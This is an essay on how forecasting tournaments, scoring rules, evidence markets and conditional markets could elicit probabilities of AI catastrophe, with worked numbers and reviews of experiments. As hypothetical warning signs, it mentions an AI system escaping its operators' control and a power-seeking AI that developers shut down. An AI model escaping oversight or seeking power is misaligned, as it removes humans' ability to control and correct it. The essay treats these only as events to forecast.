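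The flat fees are needed because traders have two incentives to misreport their forecasts. If the final trader sees a trader's forecast, that trader may exaggerate it to push the final forecast towards certainty, where agreement pays more. If the forecast is hidden, the trader would instead hedge towards what an uninformed person would say. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives fade if enough people with independent evidence trade between that trader and the final one, because their evidence outweighs any one person's influence. The *k* traders on the flat fee fill this gap.

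*k* must be larger when the evidence is weaker. In the earlier example, where the test flags 90% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones, the paper's formula guarantees that a trader expects the final forecast to be within 0.1 percentage points of their own belief if 16 testers follow them. If the test flags 60% of flawed systems and 40% of sound ones, the guarantee requires 262 testers. Evidence about AI catastrophe is usually of this weaker kind. With *k* at 262, a sponsor who wanted to score 50 people on average would need about 312 traders, and each would have a 57% chance of receiving only the flat fee. A smaller *k* might be enough in practice, since the formula gives an upper limit on the number needed.

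The proof that traders report honestly needs several assumptions that are hard to meet for AI catastrophe. All traders must start from the same prior, meaning the same view of how likely the event is and how evidence bears on it. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem implies that people who share a prior and keep exchanging forecasts should end up agreeing, but the tournament's participants argued for four months and still disagreed. As in an ordinary scoring-rule market, the traders' evidence must also be independent once the truth is fixed, which is unlikely for people who read the same reports and essays. Every trader must hold some evidence, but many would have only an opinion. The model also assumes that traders get evidence without effort, though finding it is most of a forecaster's work.

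The independence assumption matters most for Dana because it rules out a shared bias. If she moves the forecast from 1% to 0.1% and the others move it back, she loses $14.07. She would gain only if later traders accepted her correction, and they see only the number she moved the forecast to.

Manipulation is harder to undo here than in a market that settles on the outcome, where a trader who corrects a false price expects to profit at settlement. In this market, the last report determines everyone else's payments. Random stopping keeps anyone from choosing to be last, but if 6 of 60 traders are campaigners who arrive at random times, a campaigner will be last about one time in ten. That campaigner loses no money by misreporting, because the last *k* traders get the flat fee. A campaigner who raises the forecast from 1% to 5% before the last *k* reports loses about $25 if the market returns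 to 1%. But in the paper's equilibrium, later traders treat any plausible report as honest evidence, so the market would not fully return.

### Experiments with markets that settle themselves

Real traders may behave more simply than theory predicts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that the question itself is the only thing every trader can be sure the others have noticed, so traders should settle on a convention of answering it at face value, as if the outcome would settle the market. Their laboratory experiment found very similar trading in markets with and without an outside outcome.

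Lehmann describes a larger test, published by Ahlstrom-Vij in 2020, in which traders saw draws from an urn and bet play money on the share of black balls. Markets that ended at a random moment and paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so traders may not have known which kind of market they were in. An earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues, with 78 people, found three self-resolving designs slightly less accurate than an ordinary market. That comparison is hard to use because those designs did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

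People who do understand such a game can learn to exploit it. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, pairs of online workers repeatedly reported a private signal and were paid according to how their reports compared. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while a control group on a flat fee was more honest. This was a harsh test of peer-based pay, because cheating was easy and honest reporting took no effort. Peer-based pay looks better when information takes work to acquire. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, people guessed which of two boxes held a certain mix of marbles and could do unpaid extra tasks to see more draws. Those who could win a bet on other people's guesses did more of these tasks than people without a reward, but fewer than people betting on the true answer.

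None of these experiments used the payment rule of Srinivasan and colleagues, who name empirical tests as the most important next step. The face-value results are encouraging for sponsors, but when a crowd answers a question at face value, its answers also reflect any bias that the question's wording creates.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, can sometimes reward a minority that is right. Respondents choose an answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. For Event A, the answers could be bands such as "under 0.1%" and "1% to 10%".

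Suppose the question's wording misleads 80% of a panel into choosing "1% to 10%", and they expect almost everyone to agree. The other 20% notice the problem and choose "under 0.1%", but expect most people to be misled. The low answer is then more common than the panel predicted, so it scores well. Dana would benefit if others on her panel noticed the problem too. If she is the only one, a single low answer in a large panel is hardly more than the panel predicted, and if nobody notices, the method has nothing to detect.

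The evidence for the method is limited. According to Lehmann, most studies told participants that honest answers would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring. Participants answered more honestly, but these studies tested the effect of the promise rather than the method. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants got no such promise and saw only their running scores. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the experiment went on.

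The scores can also reward low and high answers while penalising those in between. In a study of long-term energy prices, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% received high scores, as did those who expected a rise of 51% or more, but those who expected a rise in between received negative scores. If forecasters chose among risk bands, the same pattern would reward those at 0.1% and 10% and penalise those at 1%.

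Choice-matching, a related method, pairs the unanswerable question with one that will settle soon. It groups people by their long-run answer and pays each person partly for their group's accuracy on the short-run question. In Lehmann's example, someone who doubts that fusion will supply much energy by 2100 should want to be grouped with other doubters, because that person would expect them to forecast the next fusion milestone better. The method works only if long-run and short-run beliefs are correlated. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions but still disagreed strongly about extinction, so the group a person joined would make little difference to their pay.

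### Chains of forecasts

A sponsor can also pay each year's forecasters according to the next year's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a version for their market that scores each trader against the forecast made *k* steps later. This pays people sooner, but it removes the cap on the sponsor's losses. Suppose one trader moves the forecast from 1% to 2% and is scored against a later forecast of 3%, and the next moves it back to 1% and is scored against 0.1%. The sponsor pays them $10.95 and $9.45, although the forecast is back where it started.

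Chains handle a shared bias better than reciprocal scoring does, because the later panel may have discovered the mistake. Dana can move the forecast from 1% to 0.1% and profit even if next year's panel only partly agrees with her, as long as its forecast is below about 0.39%.

For Event A, a chain also passes information back correctly. If the disaster happens in 2028, the next panel will report 100%, so today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the next panel might give. Any distortion in the last panel's forecast passes back as well. If that panel is paid on the outcome and has a λ of 0.5, it reports half the true odds, and every earlier panel does best by predicting the halved figure.

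The chain fails for Event B because next year's panel will exist only if humanity does. Suppose everyone puts the chance of extinction before 2036 at 1%, spread evenly over nine years, and a new panel forecasts the remaining risk each January. The last panel, paid a flat fee, honestly reports the final year's risk of 0.11%. The panel before it believes the remaining risk is 0.22%, but it is paid only if the last panel exists to report 0.11%, so it reports 0.11% too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier panel, so the first also reports 0.11%, a ninth of what it believes. Asking each panel about the next nine years instead of the years up to 2036 removes this problem if the risk is steady, but not if it is rising. Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem by paying forecasters within days.

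Chains also underweight dangers that arrive without warning. If a system would look harmless until it acted, no later panel would be more worried than today's, so forecasters would gain nothing by reporting a higher risk early.

### Judgment by survivors

A sponsor can ask a later panel to estimate what the risk was. In 2036, experts could review a decade of incidents, near misses and company records that had since become public, and decide what probability would have been reasonable in 2026. The sponsor could then pay the original forecasters according to how close they came to that probability. This gives the sponsor a way to score forecasts even if Event A never happens, as is likely.

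Karger and colleagues' second experiment shows how hard the grading would be. They compared the forecasters' ranking of Covid policies with studies published later. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last, and a study of 114 European areas also found limits on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, and later studies found weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues respond that their order was much stricter than the ones most studies examined. A panel awarding prizes would have to decide whether to accept that response.

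Hindsight adds another bias, because after a quiet decade a panel may conclude that the risk was always tiny, even though ten quiet years are consistent with an annual risk of 26%. A shared mistake from 2026 may have disappeared by then, so Dana has a better chance than under reciprocal scoring. But the forecasters will also expect the panel to be complacent and will report lower risks than they believe.

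Only survivors can sit on the panel for Event B, and their verdict depends on how the risk arises. All three rows below assume that the panel always learns exactly how dangerous AI turned out to be and that the chance of extinction is 1%.

| How the risk arises | Average verdict of a surviving panel |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction | 0.91% |
| A 2% chance that AI carries a 50% risk | 0.51% |
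| A 1% chance that AI makes extinction certain | 0% |

Survivors can judge a danger that humanity had some chance of escaping. In the last row there is no such chance, so any panel that meets will correctly find that its own world was never in danger. Forecasters who expect this will report a probability of zero.

### Evidence markets

All of these methods use opinions as a substitute for facts. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts. The market uses a log-scoring dealer whose *b* shrinks as good evidence accumulates. A trader who submits evidence without changing the forecast receives the reduction in *b* multiplied by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This payment is never negative.

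This rewards evidence most when the forecast is 50%. If a piece of evidence then lowers *b* by $100, the trader earns $69 whether or not the disaster happens. At a forecast of 0.1%, the trader earns 10 cents if there is no disaster and $691 if there is one, or about 79 cents on average. A trader therefore earns almost nothing for evidence about a rare disaster unless the disaster happens, so the payout weight matters again.

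The market can also settle without an outcome. Once traders have submitted a set number of items, the operator calculates the share that supports each answer and draws the winner at random, giving better-supported answers a higher chance. Raising a setting called the temperature weakens the evidence's effect on these chances. Hossain and colleagues need it high enough that a trader can't gain much by withholding evidence. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of all the evidence, and the sponsor wants a guarantee that withholding it can't shift the chance of "yes" by more than half a percentage point. The paper's guarantee then requires a temperature of at least 10, which keeps the chance of settling "yes" between 47.5% and 52.5%. Traders on Event A would be forecasting a draw close to a coin toss. At a temperature low enough to allow a 0.1% chance, the guarantee would only rule out shifts larger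 than about 35 points.

The paper's answer is that the sponsor can ignore the draw and use the evidence directly. That works for its main example, choosing the best AI model for a task, where each piece of evidence is a model's right or wrong answer to a test question. But 60 alarming incident reports and 40 reassuring safety tests don't make Event A 60% likely.

Someone also has to check the evidence, and other traders can't be trusted to do it because they have money on the result. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge. Traders who think it has made a mistake can stake money on an appeal, which they lose if the decision is upheld. Hossain and colleagues admit that the judge remains a central point of failure. A model trained on the same essays the forecasters have read could also share their bias.

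Even so, Dana is better off here than under the other methods, because she can explain why everyone is wrong. She could submit a survey in which changing the question's format moved the median from 1% to 0.1%, and later traders could read it and correct their forecasts. But if her evidence lowered *b* by $100 while the forecast stood at 1%, she would earn only about $1 unless the disaster happened. For Event A or Event B, a sponsor would do better to pay a flat fee for each useful piece of evidence and use another method to elicit the probability.

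## Conditional markets on warning signs and policies

A forecast of Event A is more useful if the sponsor also learns how it would change after some other event, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control or a government licensing large training runs. The sponsor can elicit this directly with a conditional market, in which trades stand only if a stated condition occurs. Otherwise, the operator cancels the trades and refunds everyone.

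Suppose a contract pays $1 if Event A happens, with a refund unless an AI system escapes before the end of 2028. Write *w* for the chance of an escape, *p* for the chance of Event A if there is one, and *c* for the price. Without an escape the buyer neither gains nor loses, so the expected profit is

*w* × (*p* − *c*)

This is zero when *c* equals *p*, whatever *w* is. The price should therefore settle at the market's estimate of the chance of Event A given an escape, and traders need no opinion on how likely an escape is.

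In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets the same number from ordinary contracts, using a war and a troop movement as his example. For Event A, an exchange would take $1 and issue two claims, one paying $1 if there is an escape and the other paying $1 if there is not. Holders could split each claim again according to whether Event A happens. If "escape" sells for 10 cents and "escape and Event A" for 0.32 cents, the ratio implies a 3.2% chance of Event A after an escape. A called-off bet at 3.2 cents amounts to buying the joint claim with 0.032 "escape" claims instead of cash. If there is no escape, both claims are worthless and neither side loses anything.

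### Splitting the forecast at a warning sign

A sponsor can use conditional forecasts to break a distant question into a part that settles soon and a remainder. With an escape as the warning sign, the numbers might be:

| | Chance | Chance of Event A in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape by the end of 2028 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| No escape | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Total | | | 0.50% |

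The sponsor can score the 10% forecast in January 2029. Rejecting a 0.5% forecast as too high would take about twenty times as many settled questions as rejecting a 10% forecast.

Conditioning on a warning sign only helps if the sign is closely connected to the disaster. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such signs. The ultimate question was whether AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events at successive dates that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot. Linking these events to the final outcome gives a conditional tree, in which each branch has its own probability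 of extinction.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and ranked them by how much each answer should change a forecaster's mind. Write *u* for the forecaster's current probability of extinction, *s* for the chance of the sign, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ for the probabilities of extinction with and without it. The value of the question is

*s* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *s*) × D(*u*₀, *u*)

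Here D is the relative entropy, which also sets a trader's expected profit in a log-scoring market. An almost impossible event scores low even if it would change the forecast greatly, and so does a likely event that would not change it. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. This gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about that question they should expect to lose by learning whether the event happens. For the escape in the table above, the share is about 14%.

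### What the trees found

Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, then spent around 20 minutes on each question that passed. Eleven experts each answered a few of the same questions. The average probability given to extinction by AI was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. The table lists six of the warning signs.

| Warning sign | Deadline | Chance, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
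|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
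| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The researchers also asked the superforecasters about popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions settling by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

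The ranking of individual signs is much weaker evidence. No two signs differed significantly, and one superforecaster accounts for most of the result in the second row. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which by the formula removes 25% of their uncertainty. The average reduction for the other seven was about 0.5%. The same person's answers make the group's averages inconsistent. On average, the event had a 16% chance and multiplied the risk of extinction by 13. An event with a 16% chance can multiply a risk by at most about six, because otherwise the risk from cases where the event happens would exceed the total risk.

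Individuals made this mistake too. McCaslin and colleagues' survey software prompted people to revise their answers whenever their probability of the warning sign, multiplied by their probability of extinction given that sign, exceeded their overall probability of extinction. Many initially struggled to give consistent answers. The researchers also warn that nobody knows how accurate people's conditional forecasts are. When the AI models that forecast simulated games were given a relevant fact, they changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

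Superforecasters found signs of concrete harm most informative, while the experts' most informative sign was a failure to align AI. The groups were small, so this difference could be noise, but if a sponsor picks signs with only one group, the results probably won't sway the other.

The first row is one of the few published forecasts of something close to Event A. It gives a 6% chance by 2050 of a disaster with ten times Event A's death toll, which is about 2% over nine years if the risk is spread evenly. Unlike Event A, it excludes deliberate attacks. The figure comes from seven people, so it's a rough guide at best. The sign is also useless as a warning to anyone trying to prevent Event A, because it appears only after a much worse disaster has happened.

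Seven superforecasters also considered all sixteen combinations of four signs. The group thought there was a 2.82% chance that experts would judge the pathogens feasible and that AI would cause the million deaths. If both happened, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. It would be 10.7 times the starting estimate if all four signs appeared and 0.3 times if none did. However, the starting estimate had been 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people had raised their estimates since then, one from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of events in between or because they had thought through the scenarios.

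### The part that nobody can score

The first tree questions settle in 2030, and even the most informative of them would leave more than 96% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and almost 99% of the experts'. Nobody can score the forecasts of what would follow a warning sign if the sign never appears, and if it does appear, those forecasts stay open until 2100. In August 2024 the institute posted its ultimate question, four signs and four conditional pairs on a forecasting site. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the series an end date of 1 July 2100.

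Accurate forecasts of a warning sign don't correct a bad estimate of the chance that Event A follows it. If the true chance of Event A after an escape is 0.32% instead of 3.2%, the total chance of Event A falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%, and even a perfect record of forecasting escapes would not reveal the error. A market on near misses has the same limitation.

McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once the 2030 answers are known and comparing their new estimates with the ones they predicted they would hold. Someone who predicted a jump from 0.1% to 10% but moves only to 0.2% after the event misjudged how it would change their beliefs. This check is easy to run and doesn't need a catastrophe, but a person can pass it and still be wrong about the risk. A market offers a similar check, because the conditional contract becomes an ordinary one on the day of the escape. If an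 ordinary contract on Event A had been trading at 0.5%, it should jump to about 3.2%.

For Event B, splitting the question doesn't help, because buyers still can't collect and the conditional price falls towards zero too.

### Too little profit in a conditional price

Officials can use the same contracts to compare policies. For example, a market can estimate the chance of Event A if a government adopts a licensing law and the chance if it doesn't. Hanson's conditional refuge tickets apply the same idea to places in a shelter.

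Suppose the law has a 10% chance of passing, and the market conditional on its passing prices Event A at 1% when the right figure is 0.5%. A trader who knows this buys "no" for 99 cents. If the law passes, they have a 99.5% chance of gaining 1 cent and a 0.5% chance of losing 99 cents, for an expected gain of half a cent. If it doesn't pass, they get a refund, so the overall expected gain is 0.05 cents on 99 cents locked up, or $500 on $990,000. Over nine years that is less than 0.006% a year, and the gain would disappear if the market paid interest that much below what the trader could earn elsewhere.

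If the operator refunded everyone when no law was adopted within one year, the money would be locked up for 1.8 years on average instead of nine, which would raise the yearly return about fivefold. A joint claim on "law and no Event A" would cost 9.9 cents and be worth 9.95 cents, giving the same expected profit on a tenth of the deposit. But the buyer would lose the 9.9 cents if the law failed, and few people would take that risk for a 0.5% return.

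A scoring-rule dealer always offers to trade, but the reward for correcting a price is still small. With *b* at $1,000, moving the price from 1% to a correct 0.5% earns $1.55 on average in an ordinary market and 15 cents in this conditional market. To restore the $1.55, the sponsor would have to raise *b* tenfold. If the market opened at 0.1%, the sponsor would then need a reserve of about $69,000 for one policy. Hanson points out that *N* events allow roughly *N*² conditional pairs, so a sponsor can't afford to subsidise more than a few.

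*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues that even a contract priced at 50% and worth 80% is not worth correcting if half of all trades end in refunds, because a savings account pays 4%. That example is too pessimistic, since the trade has an expected return of 30%, which beats 4% a year over any period shorter than about 6.7 years. But at the prices relevant to Event A, the argument holds by a wide margin. *Mantic Monday* complains that traders bet on sport and neglect questions such as whether AI will be misaligned, some because they are distant or conditional.

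Comparing two conditional prices largely cancels the distortion that arises when a dollar is worth more to traders after the disaster. If it is worth twice as much (λ = 2), true chances of 1% without the law and 0.5% with it show up as prices of about 1.98% and 0.995%, so the law still appears to halve the risk. This requires the same λ in both markets. The cost of waiting for payment doesn't cancel in this way, because two contracts that pay no interest could both trade near 30%.

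### When the danger brings the policy

Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very dangerous. The law halves the risk whether or not it is, and the government, which has better information than the traders, usually adopts the law only if AI is very dangerous.

| | High danger | Low danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A without the law | 2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Event A with the law | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
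| Chance the government adopts it | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the law passes, the dangerous world is nine times as likely as the other, so the price with the law is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%. If it doesn't pass, the price is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%. Both prices are correct forecasts, but an official who read them as the effect of the law would conclude that it more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it.

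Even a less well-informed government could make the prices misleading. If it adopted the law 70% of the time in the dangerous world and 30% of the time in the safe one, the two prices would be nearly equal and the law would look useless.

Statisticians call this confounding. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, in which people who take a medicine may do worse than others because they were ill to begin with. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the argument with an imagined presidential election, in which a society that uses such markets to govern itself picks the wrong candidate.

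Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and conditional markets choose the policies that best achieve them. He has discussed selection bias in such markets for years. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of share prices that could follow from each choice, while the board knows the exact figures. Traders therefore price each choice using only the cases in which the board would make it. In his example, dismissal is better on average, but the conditional price is higher for keeping the chief executive.

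Hanson regards this as a deliberate worst case, and shows that most other patterns of share prices don't reverse the advice. That may be true of chief executives, but a law against AI disasters is different because officials are supposed to adopt it when they see danger. The difference between dangerous and safe worlds (tenfold in the example) can also be far larger than the effect of any law.

### The coin market

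The dispute led to an experiment on Manifold, which Dynomight devised and the user Bolton Bailey set up. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes the rules. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands. Once trading closes, the coin with the higher price is flipped and bets on the other are refunded. Dynomight predicted that traders would overprice coin B.

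Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, although everyone knew that coin A was the better bet at that point. They were right to, because they would be left holding coin B only if it was certain to pay out. If it turned out to be tails, its price would collapse, coin A would be chosen instead, and they would get their money back.

Hanson accepts the result but says it occurs only when somebody learns something after traders set the price, and the decision then depends on what they learned. To avoid this, he recommends that officials who know more than the market trade in it or publish what they know. He also recommends that they announce the moment of decision in advance and use only the prices from just before it. In the licensing example, if officials revealed that the world was dangerous, the prices would become 1% with the law and 2% without it, and the advice would be correct. Dynomight also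 found that the coin prices were right by the time the market closed.

Both remedies are harder to apply to AI. The evidence that would persuade a government to act may be an unpublished safety test or secret intelligence, and an official who traded on it would be doing the kind of insider trading that regulators most want to stop in markets on war. Laws also take years to pass, and new evidence can arrive at any stage.

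For decisions without a fixed date, Hanson suggests asking at each step whether to act now or wait. In the example, the market would put Event A at 0.55% if the government adopted the law this week, assuming officials had no secret information yet. If officials waited until they knew which world they were in, then adopted the law in 90% or 10% of cases as before, the probability would be about 0.65%. The comparison correctly favors adopting the law now, and the gap is small because waiting keeps the option of acting later.

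Some critics argue that the problem survives even if the market makes the decision, because traders hold private clues about the danger. Early traders expect the law to pass only if other traders turn out to be worried, so if it passes and their bets stand, that is itself evidence of danger. The coin market has the same problem, except that the information comes from the organiser's announcement instead of other traders' clues. Hanson proposes paying more for information just before the market measures its final price, so that traders reveal their clues in time. Nobody has shown that this would work when the clues are scattered among thousands of people, which is when a market would be most useful.

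### Deciding by lot

Deciding by lottery removes the link between the danger and the decision. Hanson proposes that a government randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made, since skipping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unplanned one.

In the licensing example, this raises the ordinary price without the law only from 0.38% to 0.45%, because most cases without a law are still cases where the government saw little danger. A commenter on the post asked whether the contract would have to be conditional on the random draw itself, and it would. A contract that stands only if the lottery blocks the law would trade at 1.82%, compared with 0.91% when the law goes ahead, which correctly shows that the law halves the risk in the situations where the government wants it. For the ordinary prices to show any benefit, the government would have to settle nearly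 half of its decisions by tossing a coin.

The lottery removes confounding but makes the market thinner. It blocks the law only 2.5% of the time, so a trader who corrects a half-point error in the contract for that case earns an average of about 0.0125 cents per 99 cents staked. The lottery also makes manipulation cheap. With *b* at $1,000, a company that disliked the law could push that contract's price from 1.82% to 0.5%, below the price with the law, and would lose 26 cents on average.

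Randomness also gives traders a reason to be honest, which they can lack when the decision simply follows the better price. Conditional markets that guide a choice are called *decision markets*. Suppose the price of Event A is 0.5% with the law, which is correct, and 0.6% without it, when the true risk is 1%. A trader who corrects the second price earns nothing, because the law passes and the operator refunds the trade. The trader does better to push the price with the law up to 1.1% first. The law then fails, the operator refunds that trade, and with *b* at $1,000 the trader earns about $1.12 on average from correcting the other price, while the risk of Event A doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Othman and Sandholm found this kind of manipulation in certain decision markets, according to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026). The manipulation depends on trading last, since someone else could profit by moving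 the first price back.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that no scoring rule always prevents this if the option with the best price is always chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem that a decision market gives strict incentives for honesty only if every option has some chance of being picked. The sponsor can then scale up the payments for unlikely options, so that traders expect as much from each market as if it always settled. For an option with a 5% chance, payments must be 20 times as large, which raises the maximum loss from $6,908 to about $138,000.

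The same 2021 paper proposes a simpler alternative to the lottery. If people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers, they can't be sure what the decision will be, and under some assumptions this uncertainty can replace the lottery. This method suits a sealed poll better than a market. A poll can also ask directly for the effect of a law by telling forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether it passed. Reciprocal scoring of Covid policies worked similarly, without refunds or locked-up money, but it could only reward agreement among forecasters.

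### Tests so far

Few organisations have used conditional markets to make decisions, and none of the tests involved rare events. In a game of rock, paper, scissors on Manifold, traders chose the moves through conditional bets and beat a single opponent 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on the results of randomised experiments that the author ran on themselves, a design that avoids confounding. Only two had finished, and the author calls the statistics bad practice.

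The largest test comes from Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compares a play-money market with an expert council. Each chose five of 22 projects for grants of 100,000 of the group's tokens, to increase the money that users deposit in applications on its blockchains. The market ran for 84 days to 12 June 2025 and had 430 forecasters after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

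The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of being chosen. The market also picked the worst performer of all the projects chosen. A council member objected that the council had little more than a list of names to go on, which would make its choices a weak comparison for the market's.

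The market's numerical forecasts were much worse than its choice of projects. It forecast growth of about $239 million for its five projects, but a commenter put the actual figure at around $31 million. It ranked Rocket Pool first, with a forecast of $59 million, but that project's deposits stayed at zero. The top ten forecasts were all between $37 million and $59 million, close to the 50 million play tokens that Optimism had put into the market at the start. Optimism thinks that number may have served as an anchor. Because the market used play money, nobody had a reason to correct the high forecasts, and projects could gain by inflating their own. A market on Event A could stay anchored to its opening price in the same way, with fewer corrections, because its outcome would come after nine years instead of 84 days.

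Optimism asked forecasters how much each project would grow *if* it received a grant. A project that was going to grow anyway would score well even if the grant had no effect. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* therefore estimates the effect of the grants separately, by comparing projects just above the cutoff for a grant with those just below. A sponsor can do this with 22 projects and a result in three months, but not with a single law, because we can't observe the same world both with and without it.
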